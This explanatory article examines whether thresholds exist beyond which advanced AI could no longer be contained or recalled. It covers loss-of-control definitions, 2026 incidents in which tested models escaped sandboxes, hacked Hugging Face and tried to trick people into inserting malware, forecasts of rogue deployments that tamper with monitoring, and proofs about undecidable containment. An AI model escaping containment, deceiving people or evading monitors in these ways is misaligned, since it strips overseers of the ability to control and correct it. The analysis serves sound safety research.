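# Thresholds beyond which advanced AI could no longer be contained or reversed

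## Containment, recall and the idea of a threshold

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on the claim that there is a threshold beyond which people could no longer keep AI systems within limits or switch them off when they misbehave. The proposed threshold varies, and may be a level of ability, a number of running systems or a degree of reliance on them. Some writers fear a program that copies itself faster than anyone can delete it, while others fear a society that has forgotten how to manage without its machines. Whether such thresholds exist depends partly on what "contained" and "reversed" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

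An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the function, often many billions of them, until the outputs are good. The resulting numbers, called weights, fit into ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers deploy a model, or put it to use, on servers they control, so customers reach it over the internet and never hold the weights. A model can also work as an AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The weights and the much smaller program that connects them to the tools can be on different computers with different owners.

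### Containment, recall and the point of no return

Containment means keeping an AI system's copies and actions within limits that people have set and can enforce. An agent can break containment without copying itself, by acting where it has no permission. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a case disclosed in August 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. During the institute's tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations, and tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project.

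The words "can enforce" in the definition make control depend on more than the AI itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that describes any system of control as a loop. A controller monitors a process through sensors, compares the readings with its understanding of how the process works, and intervenes through actuators. Control fails when the process goes outside its safety limits, which can happen because a sensor misses something, a signal arrives late or the controller misunderstands the process. It can fail in these ways even if every AI in the loop is working exactly as its developers trained it to.

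Recall means removing a system and all its working copies from use after it has been deployed or has spread. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses a weaker definition, "any measure aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A measure can therefore count as a recall even if it misses most of the copies. (The same article defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.) For a threshold claim, only actual removal matters, because one surviving copy is enough to make more.

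A failure of containment is usually called "loss of control", and the best-known definitions disagree about whether it must be permanent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a lapse of a few hours. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, found the same disagreement across the wider literature and proposed grades instead. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe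 as an event can be, and their example is human extinction.

They place events on two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard the harm is to interrupt. Separating the two is useful, but their grades partly undo the separation. The only permanent grade is also the most severe, so there is no name for an outcome that nobody can reverse but that does little harm. The case of a published model, discussed below, is an example.

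A point of no return is the moment after which an outcome can no longer be prevented or undone with the means available. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it refers to the point beyond which an aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to fly home. Nothing noticeable happens on board when the aircraft passes it. A larger fuel tank moves the point further out, so it depends on equipment as much as on distance.

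### Three meanings of "infeasible"

The claim that containment or recall is infeasible can mean three things. The strongest version is that it is impossible in principle, whatever resources are available, and the evidence for this would have to be something like a mathematical proof or a law of nature. A weaker version is that it is impossible with current means, though a method may exist on paper or be achievable with a few years' work. The weakest is that a working method exists, but the people who could use it would rather live with the problem than make the sacrifices it requires.

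Climate policy makes a distinction close to the first two. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, separates a hard limit to adaptation, where no action can avoid an intolerable risk, from a soft limit, where options may exist but are not currently available. A soft limit can move. The sacrifice an action requires can also rise or fall. A less demanding method reduces it, and a graver threat makes people willing to accept more.

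The most detailed study of last-resort measures, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, mixes the two weaker meanings. It considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had spread around the world or was about to. One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres directly beneath each blast, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field inside it tenfold, and data centres may have comparable protection. It is therefore doubtful that the means exist to stop the AI this way,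 and the attempt could also do unacceptable harm, because it could wreck the power grid and would look to other nuclear powers like a first strike.

Shutting down the internet has the same two defects, according to Vermeer. The network has too many redundant routes to be shut down completely, and essential services would fail along with it. A third option, releasing specialised programs to hunt the rogue AI, is speculative, and those programs could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. This is good evidence about a late and extreme stage, but it has little bearing on earlier stages because the study leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. It also has no bearing on whether containment is impossible in principle.

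### How a small change produces a different kind of outcome

A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a small further change produces a different kind of outcome. The shift from one kind of behaviour to the other is called a regime change. A system can cross a threshold and undergo a regime change even if the cause is gradual.

The simplest example is repeated multiplication. Suppose something that spreads, such as an infection, starts with 100 cases, and the number of current cases is multiplied by a fixed factor *g* in every round. After *n* rounds there are 100 × *g*ⁿ cases. The first round leaves 95 cases if *g* is 0.95 and 105 if *g* is 1.05, a difference few observers would think important. After ten rounds the counts are about 60 and 163. After fifty, the first outbreak is nearly over, with about 8 cases, while the second has grown to about 1,150.

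The threshold lies at *g* = 1, where cases switch from shrinking to growing. A step of the same size elsewhere, such as from 1.05 to 1.15, changes only the speed of growth. A smooth change in a cause can therefore alter the kind of outcome. A threshold can also be hard to see from close by. Anyone who can measure *g* only to within a tenth cannot tell 0.95 from 1.05, and the early counts give little help. The formula also doesn't predict a final size, because real growth slows as fewer people or computers are left to infect.

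Growth past this threshold can still be reversed. If someone brings the factor back down to 0.95 after the fiftieth round, the 1,150 cases shrink to 100 again in about 48 rounds. Reversal can become impossible, however, when the response has a fixed capacity. Suppose the cases would grow by 5 per cent a round without intervention, and a crew can remove at most ten per round. At 190 cases, growth adds 9.5 and the crew removes 10, so the total slowly falls. At 210 cases, growth adds 10.5 and the crew falls further behind every round. The break-even number is 200, and above it this crew can no longer stop the growth. A crew twice as large would move this point of no return to 400.

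### Hysteresis, and the difference between sudden and permanent

Some systems show hysteresis, meaning that their state depends on their history as well as on present conditions. Once such a system has changed, restoring its old state requires reducing the cause well below the level at which the change began.

*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) documents a measured case, using some thirty years of records from Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands. Phosphorus from sewage works and farmland fed algae, the water turned murky, and the underwater plants vanished in the late 1960s, at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus from more than 3 grams to about 1 gram per square metre a year. The algae declined promptly, but the water stayed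 murky. The plants came back only at levels below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had disappeared, and the whole lake was not clear again until 1996.

The murky state had become self-sustaining. Wind and bottom-feeding fish, mainly bream, kept stirring up sediment that no plants held down, and the murk kept the plants from returning. Full recovery came after commercial fishing had reduced the number of bream. The researchers caution that field records alone cannot formally prove cause and effect. Still, the case illustrates why "stop doing what caused it" can be poor advice once a threshold has been crossed, since the remedy that worked included fishing, which had nothing to do with the original cause.

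Hysteresis makes a change hard to reverse but does not make it fast, so reversibility and speed need separate tests. The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021) defines abrupt change by speed alone, as change substantially faster than is typical of the system's history. *Appendix 1 Glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), part of a report on climate tipping points, treats a change as irreversible if it persists under the conditions that triggered it or takes much longer to undo than it took to happen.

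A puddle's freezing is abrupt but reversible, since a fall of one degree turns water into ice and a rise of one degree turns it back. Sea level, by contrast, rises gradually with each increment of warming, and the IPCC calls the consequences long-lasting and irreversible. The popular term "tipping point" blurs this distinction between abrupt and irreversible change. In the IPCC definition reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point*, a system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", whereas one definition in the *tipping point* entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, requires both rapid change and no return. Abrams and colleagues note that thresholds are a much broader class than tipping points.

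Some warnings about AI describe a sudden loss of control, and others describe a loss over years. Barrett and colleagues observe that either could happen. The slower loss may be no easier to reverse.

### Three cases

Suppose an agent obtains a password, uses it to rent a server and works there unnoticed for two days, until the cloud company closes the account and wipes the machine. Containment failed because the agent was running outside the limits its developer had set, but recall succeeded if this was the only stray copy. If the server held only the program that connects to the model, and the weights never left the developer's computers, the developer could also have stopped the agent by refusing its requests. But if the agent had used the two days to set up further working copies of itself (autonomous replication), closing the account would remove only one of an unknown number of copies.

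Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and regrets it a month later. No system has escaped, because the company lifted the limits itself. It can delete its own files, which would count as a recall under the European definition if deployers had been using the model, but the copies on other people's disks would still work. Complete recall is possible in principle, since the copies are finite in number and each sits on a physical machine. It is impossible with current means because nobody has a list of the machines, and searching every computer in the world would cost more than almost any model could justify. The release became irreversible with the first downloads that the company could not trace, though this matters little if the model is harmless.

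The last case is a hospital that uses an AI system to assign beds, check prescriptions and order supplies. The only copy is in a known room and has a working off switch, so containment is intact and recall would take a minute. But the staff who knew the old procedures have retired, the paper forms are gone, and switching the system off tonight would endanger patients. Recall is infeasible only in the sense that it would do too much harm, and how much harm it would do depends on how long the hospital has to prepare. A hospital that cannot do without the system tonight might manage in two years, after retraining its staff. The case also involves hysteresis, because using the system a little less would not bring the lost skills back.

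A warning that applies to one of these cases may therefore be false of the others. A better off switch would do nothing for the hospital, and retraining nurses would not retrieve a single downloaded file. Writers who warn of a threshold have attached it to at least seven quantities:

- ability, meaning what a single system can do, including against the measures that hold it;
- speed of improvement, especially where AI systems help to build their successors;
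- spread, or how many new copies each existing copy produces before someone removes it;
- the number of agents working together, with the ability of each unchanged;
- the availability of weights to people outside the developer's control;
- dependence, or what it would cost to do without the system;
- response time, compared with how fast the unwanted process moves.

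## The argument that containment fails beyond a threshold

Whichever quantity a warning picks out, the reasoning tends to run the same way, and it is older than today's technology. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who wrote in the early 1950s that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should therefore expect them to take control. Turing moved straight from machines being abler to machines being in charge. Filling the gap takes five premises:

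1. Some quantity, such as the ability of AI agents, is rising.
2. Containment works only while defenders (developers, network operators, governments) keep a margin over that quantity.
3. At some value that AI will actually reach, the margin is gone.
4. The crossing does not correct itself.
5. Clear warning may come too late for anyone to respond.

If all five hold, people have to act before the crossing, while the evidence still looks incomplete.

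A rising quantity supports the premise only if it bears on containment. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this revealed very little about its ability to practise law. Scores on hacking puzzles could mislead in the same way. Repeated trials against defences like those in real use would be better evidence, and a plateau in their results would count against the premise.

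If the claim about the margin is right, defences that stop a weak system will fail against a strong one. Researchers could test this by setting agents of different ability against the same defences. A barrier that worked equally well against weak and strong systems would be a counterexample. Unplugging a computer's network cable comes close, but only until somebody needs to use the computer's output.

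The margin of containment can shrink without reaching zero. Anyone who predicts that it will reach zero should give a rough, measurable threshold and explain why nothing else would stop the agents' progress first. The prediction fails if agents run out of computers or money before that point, or if defences improve as fast as the agents do.

A loss of containment would be permanent only if something other than its original cause prevented recovery, as stirred-up sediment kept Lake Veluwe murky after phosphorus levels had fallen. For AI, possible mechanisms include copies that make further copies, and agents that disable the tools people would use to find them. A full recovery from a large escape would be strong evidence against the premise that such escapes are irreversible. Recoveries from small escapes are weaker evidence, since a response that works against a few copies may fail against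 thousands.

The claim about warning is the hardest to test. It depends on whether the time between the first clear sign and the moment the threshold is crossed is shorter than the time people need to respond. But its supporters can interpret almost any evidence to fit it, taking a quiet year to mean that the warning has not come yet and an alarming incident to mean that the threshold is near. Anyone who relies on this premise should say beforehand which observations would reassure them.

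### Russell's earlier deadline

In a podcast quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems achieve their objectives whether or not people share them. He says this follows "an earlier transition, which is much more difficult to perceive", when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. For Russell, solving that problem includes working out how to build safety into AI systems from the start.

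Suppose that loss of control is 36 months away and a solution takes 48 months of work. The last safe date to start was 12 months ago, and it passed without any visible change in the world. In general, if loss of control is *T* months away and a solution takes *S* months, the last safe start is *T* − *S* months from now. A negative value means that date has already passed.

Most of the people Russell talks to think this has already happened. Gardels's headline also places AI inside the later transition, but Russell's quoted words do not. The opinion of unnamed acquaintances is weak evidence, though OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki agrees in part. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.

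Nobody has measured either duration. If *T* could be between 24 and 48 months and *S* between 30 and 66, the latest safe start date falls between 42 months ago and 18 months from now. *S* also depends on effort. Russell says people inside the companies admit they are "not really even working on it", because each company has to release its next version before its competitors.

In the example, people could still recover after missing the date by shortening the work to 36 months or delaying the threshold by a year. Russell doubts whether they would. He sees the heads of the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which some want to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees. One of them told him that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered that the best case, since the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe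 later. If so, any warning strong enough to make governments act would itself be a disaster.

### Two forecasts from 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models being tested got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people have since used that event as a basis for forecasts with specific dates.

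Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his version of the argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He reasons that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. Because ability is growing quickly, partly because AI now helps to build its successors, he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of computers that an intruder controls, usually without their owners' knowledge, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it. In Amodei's version, greater ability is enough to create this danger, even if the agents' goals don't change.

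Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. This complicates Russell's calculation, because if researchers can make progress on a solution only once fairly dangerous models exist, the last safe date to start may come before useful work is possible.

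Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an outside investigation of the July incident, published a different forecast at the end of August. In it, agents inside an AI company set up a rogue deployment, which runs on the company's computers without the knowledge of the people responsible. Cotra thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of this within six months. The agents could then tamper with security and monitoring so that they can work undisturbed, and recruit newer, more capable models, which would entrench and extend the deployment. As staff hand over more of their work, the group could come to control the company's operations and the development of its later models. By then governments and armed forces may depend fully on those models, which would put hard power within the group's reach.

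The six months apply only to the hidden deployment, and Cotra calls the rest plausible. A path with many stages can be unlikely even when every stage is likely. If five stages each had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have about a 17 per cent chance. But the stages get harder to interrupt, because each one weakens the people and tools that could undo it. The best chance to intervene therefore comes at the beginning, when there is the least evidence of a problem. Cotra's version explains most explicitly why a crossing would not correct itself. Cotra is also unsure that another warning as clear as the July incident will arrive in time, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could paper over the problem.

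Neither forecast has come due. Cotra's six months run to the end of February 2027 and Amodei's twelve to September.

### What the critics dispute

Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security specialists answered Amodei within days. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it runs across many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next.

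These objections challenge the claim that AI will reach a value at which the margin is gone, and their strength depends on what "take over" means, which Amodei did not define. If it means running hostile code on most of the world's connected machines, the variety of the internet is a serious obstacle. Disrupting the services that most people rely on would be easier. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars in damage today, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a 2024 accident that supports the point about suppliers, in which one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

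Damage on that scale is still not permanent loss of control. A botnet that cost hundreds of billions and took months to remove would be "bounded" under the grades that Stix and colleagues proposed. Amodei's forecast describes a point of no return only if "persistent" means that nobody could ever remove the botnet, and he does not argue for that. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, comes closer to arguing for it. He told Ortutay that an agent could rent computers from another provider and pay for them itself, or run unnoticed on computers that other people were paying for, and then "they can't unplug you".

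John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover is unlikely soon because the best models need massive data centres. However, Clark describes in *Import AI 467* a prototype virus that runs a smaller, openly available model on the machines it infects.

Other critics do not accept the July incident as evidence of the agents' strength. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the security of the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to hold the agents, was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack an example of negligence. Sabin adds that the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, switched off. Getting past weak defences is little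 evidence that the agents could get past strong ones. If the margin was missing through neglect, ordinary engineering could restore it without slowing research.

This is a good objection to using the incident to measure ability. It offers less reassurance about containment, because agents face the defences that companies actually build under the commercial pressure Russell describes. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. If carelessness is common, the margin that matters is the one between agents' abilities and carelessly built defences.

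Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harms of algorithms, argues in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026) that takeover stories depend on agents working obediently and seamlessly until they turn on people, whereas real agents make mistakes all the time. Such mistakes are a reason to doubt Cotra's path, which requires agents to stay hidden through several generations of models. The objection does not apply to disruption, and O'Neil believes that AI could take down the internet.

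### Fixed and moving thresholds

The critics' most general reply is that defenders improve too. A steadily rising quantity will eventually cross a fixed threshold, but a threshold that depends on the state of the defences moves as they improve.

If the agents' ability is 60 on some scale and defenders can handle up to 100, the margin is 40. If ability rises by 5 points a month and the defences don't improve, the margin lasts eight months. If the defences improve by 3 points a month, the margin shrinks by 2 a month and lasts 20 months. If they improve by 5, the margin stays at 40, however able the agents become. In general, the margin lasts *M* / (*a* − *d*) months, where *M* is its starting size, *a* is the monthly rise in ability and *d* is the smaller monthly improvement in defences.

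Under the formula, slowing the growth of AI's abilities helps most if the critics are right that defences are improving. If defences stay fixed, cutting that growth from 5 points a month to 4 extends the time left from eight months to ten. If defences improve by 3 points a month, the same cut doubles the time left, from 20 months to 40. The benefit disappears if the slowdown also reduces the improvement in defences by 1 point, because the margin still shrinks by 2 points a month. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a similar warning that the West must not slow its defensive abilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

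Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attack. They cite Google, which has built language models into the tools it uses to test open-source software. But defenders must also patch the flaws they find. Ortutay observes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to patch their software. Each defender therefore has its own threshold, which moves as its defences improve, and agents looking for somewhere to run need only get into the systems of the slowest defenders.

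Growth may also accelerate. Suppose AI ability starts at 60 and rises by 10 per cent a month, while the defences start at 100 and gain 5 points a month. After three months the margin has slipped only from 40 to 35, so the defences might seem to be keeping up, but it vanishes in the tenth month. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's role in research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the reply, expects no sudden break either, but it argues that continuous change can still be dangerous, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too dangerous to ski down.

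### Resilience without a known threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on where a threshold lies. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, that may transform society over decades while people and institutions stay in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but dispute that the margin has to be a margin over capability. In their account, loss of control follows only if capability turns into power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people can prevent this by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and fitting circuit breakers that halt it when it passes a set limit. They also expect organisations to extend trust slowly. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, an organisation would shut it down and redesign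 it long before letting it make important decisions.

The July incident is a partial counterexample, since the agents gained access that nobody had granted. Limits on access are also meant to prevent this kind of failure, so both sides can cite the incident as evidence.

For harm that gets through, the two authors recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They sort the measures into four groups:

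- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for instance through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- measures that help whatever AI turns into, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders;
- measures that help if AI is normal, such as competition, the open release of models and having several regulators instead of one.

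Resilience is based on the premise that a threshold crossing does not correct itself. It aims to make crossings survivable and repairable, which would matter even if nobody ever found out where the threshold was. The main alternative, nonproliferation, would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be unenforceable, because the knowledge is already widespread, and brittle, because a flaw in one model that everybody relied on would affect everybody.

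They concede that the fourth group of measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But changing course takes time, so it works only if the signs appear early enough. The resilience view therefore relies on early warning, which the threshold argument assumes will not come. It also has little to offer against an outcome that is permanent from the start, and the case of the published model showed that an open release is one such outcome.

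Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how long to wait for evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one whose true probability may be zero and which further research could settle. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance early in 2025 of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project cites the first weeks of COVID-19, when some observers declined to extrapolate from Wuhan because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well elsewhere. Its members think governments should have acted on their best guess. One well-chosen case cannot establish how often such guesses come true, an objection the group anticipates by mentioning the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. Still, the asteroid is the less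 apt comparison, because astronomers could determine its path years ahead and from a safe distance, whereas people might discover a threshold in AI only by crossing it.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about control. Its members agree that control measures suit systems of roughly human ability and could buy valuable time, but they doubt that the same measures would contain an AI far more capable than the people guarding it.

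## Proofs that a superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that the limits of computing make "total containment" of an AI far more capable than people impossible in principle. A Max Planck Society press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, gave the public the same message. The paper's central proof is short and sound, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than either title suggests.

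### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A computer program either finishes eventually or runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can take any program and any input and correctly determine, in finite time, which will happen. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

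Suppose someone had a procedure, called Halts, that could always determine correctly whether a program would finish on a given input. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would finish if it received its own code as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If Contrary receives its own code, it runs for ever when Halts returns yes and finishes when Halts returns no. Halts is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

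*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar counterexample for a safety checker. An imaginary AI runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if it passes and behaves well if it fails.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to program behaviour in general. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property, such as accepting exactly one password, and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which may be easy to check. It also does not rule out settling the question for a particular program, as Fox (2024) emphasises in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*.

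### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They suppose that somebody has written a procedure, Harm, which always determines correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. A second procedure, Control, blocks the run if it would and allows it if it would not. They also suppose that "harm" has an exact definition, which is generous to the defenders. They then show that Harm cannot exist:

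1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* has no connection to the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something that harms people.
3. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and people come to harm. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* finishes.
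5. The same trick works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To judge HaltHarm correctly for this *T*, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. It would also have to correctly answer every other question that a programmer can turn into a search.

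The proof shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input, so any checker will sometimes give a wrong answer or never finish. But the proof does not identify a particular AI that nobody could check. "Undecidable" describes an infinite family of questions, and a person may be able to answer one of them with reasoning that works only for that case.

Alfonseca and colleagues' comparison with busy beavers illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a simple program that writes the most symbols of all the programs of its size that eventually stop. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues published, mathematicians had identified them only for sizes below five. The best candidate of size five stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration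 called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the size-five case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger sizes may be impossible to settle in practice, since one program of size six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

### What defenders can still do

The proof defines containment in an unusually demanding way. A control strategy must stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise, so blocking a harmless action counts as a failure. People guarding a dangerous machine can drop the requirement to allow every harmless action. They could use an automatic checker that spends up to an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe and runs the program only if it finds one. This checker always reaches a decision, and it never lets a harmful program through if its definition of harm is right and its method of proof is sound.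 But it must refuse some harmless programs, and for a complicated AI it might refuse nearly everything.

Some programs are easy to prove safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It has no loop that could run for ever and no other instructions. CSER compares proving programs safe to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. Engineers can also write a program so that its safety is easier to prove, as they have done with an operating system.

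Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. A superintelligence would need to take in the state of the world and be able to run any program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. The reply depends on this restriction. If an AI will run any code it receives, studying that particular AI is not enough, because the halting problem then applies to the code it is given. But the restriction would make AI agents less useful, since much of their usefulness today comes from writing and running code.

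An easier approach is to prove something about the container instead of the program inside it. If an operating system gives a program no way to reach the network, nobody has to predict what the program would do there. The guarantee depends on the operating system and the hardware working as specified. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a failure of this kind of barrier and did not involve undecidability.

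Limits on memory and running time remove the theoretical obstacle. A closed machine with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. A standard neural network, the kind of function behind today's AI models, performs a fixed amount of calculation for each output and always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that someone could, in principle, test it on every possible input. This is impractical because even a message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, or more than 10²⁴⁰.

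They therefore prefer to filter the outputs. A second program judges each one and substitutes an approved reply if it finds a fault. This works for any model that is certain to finish, if the judging program is correct, and they admit that defining that program is the main difficulty. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never finish, but a counter that stops it after a set number of steps guarantees that it will. They acknowledge in the earlier version of their paper that a step limit only makes questions about safety answerable. A program can still do a great deal of harm before it reaches the limit, so the title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), could wrongly suggest that stopping makes an AI safe.

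Cutting a machine's physical connections also remains possible. The proof depends on this, because its first step assumes that an isolated program cannot hurt anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the benefits of the AI, and that even a narrow channel to the outside is risky. Fox describes five experiments in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used only text chat to try to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release him, and succeeded three times. These results are evidence that people are poor gatekeepers, which would be a problem even if a perfect checker existed. Fox takes them as a reason to suspect that containment is undecidable, but they are weaker evidence for that.

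### Later objections and replies

Fox's formal objection is that containment may depend on how a machine works as well as on what it produces. A program could write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving an innocent answer. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, although another program with exactly the same outputs would keep it safe. Rice's theorem covers only outputs, so it cannot settle whether this stricter kind of containment is decidable. Fox grants that the original result follows under Alfonseca and colleagues' own definition. Fox also proves that some properties Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable, so the objection gives little reason to expect that the stricter kind of containment is decidable.

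The most recent defence of the impossibility view concerns AI that rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed, finite system is decidable, as Melo and colleagues maintain, but answers that checking it may take an impossible amount of computation. A certificate of that system's safety also would not cover its successors. Even if a program is known to be safe today, no general procedure can predict whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite, because Rice's theorem also applies to "stays safe when rewritten", which is itself a property of behaviour. In Gumbau Mezquita's view, using a second AI as the supervisor doesn't help, because any supervisor able to do the job would need a supervisor of its own.

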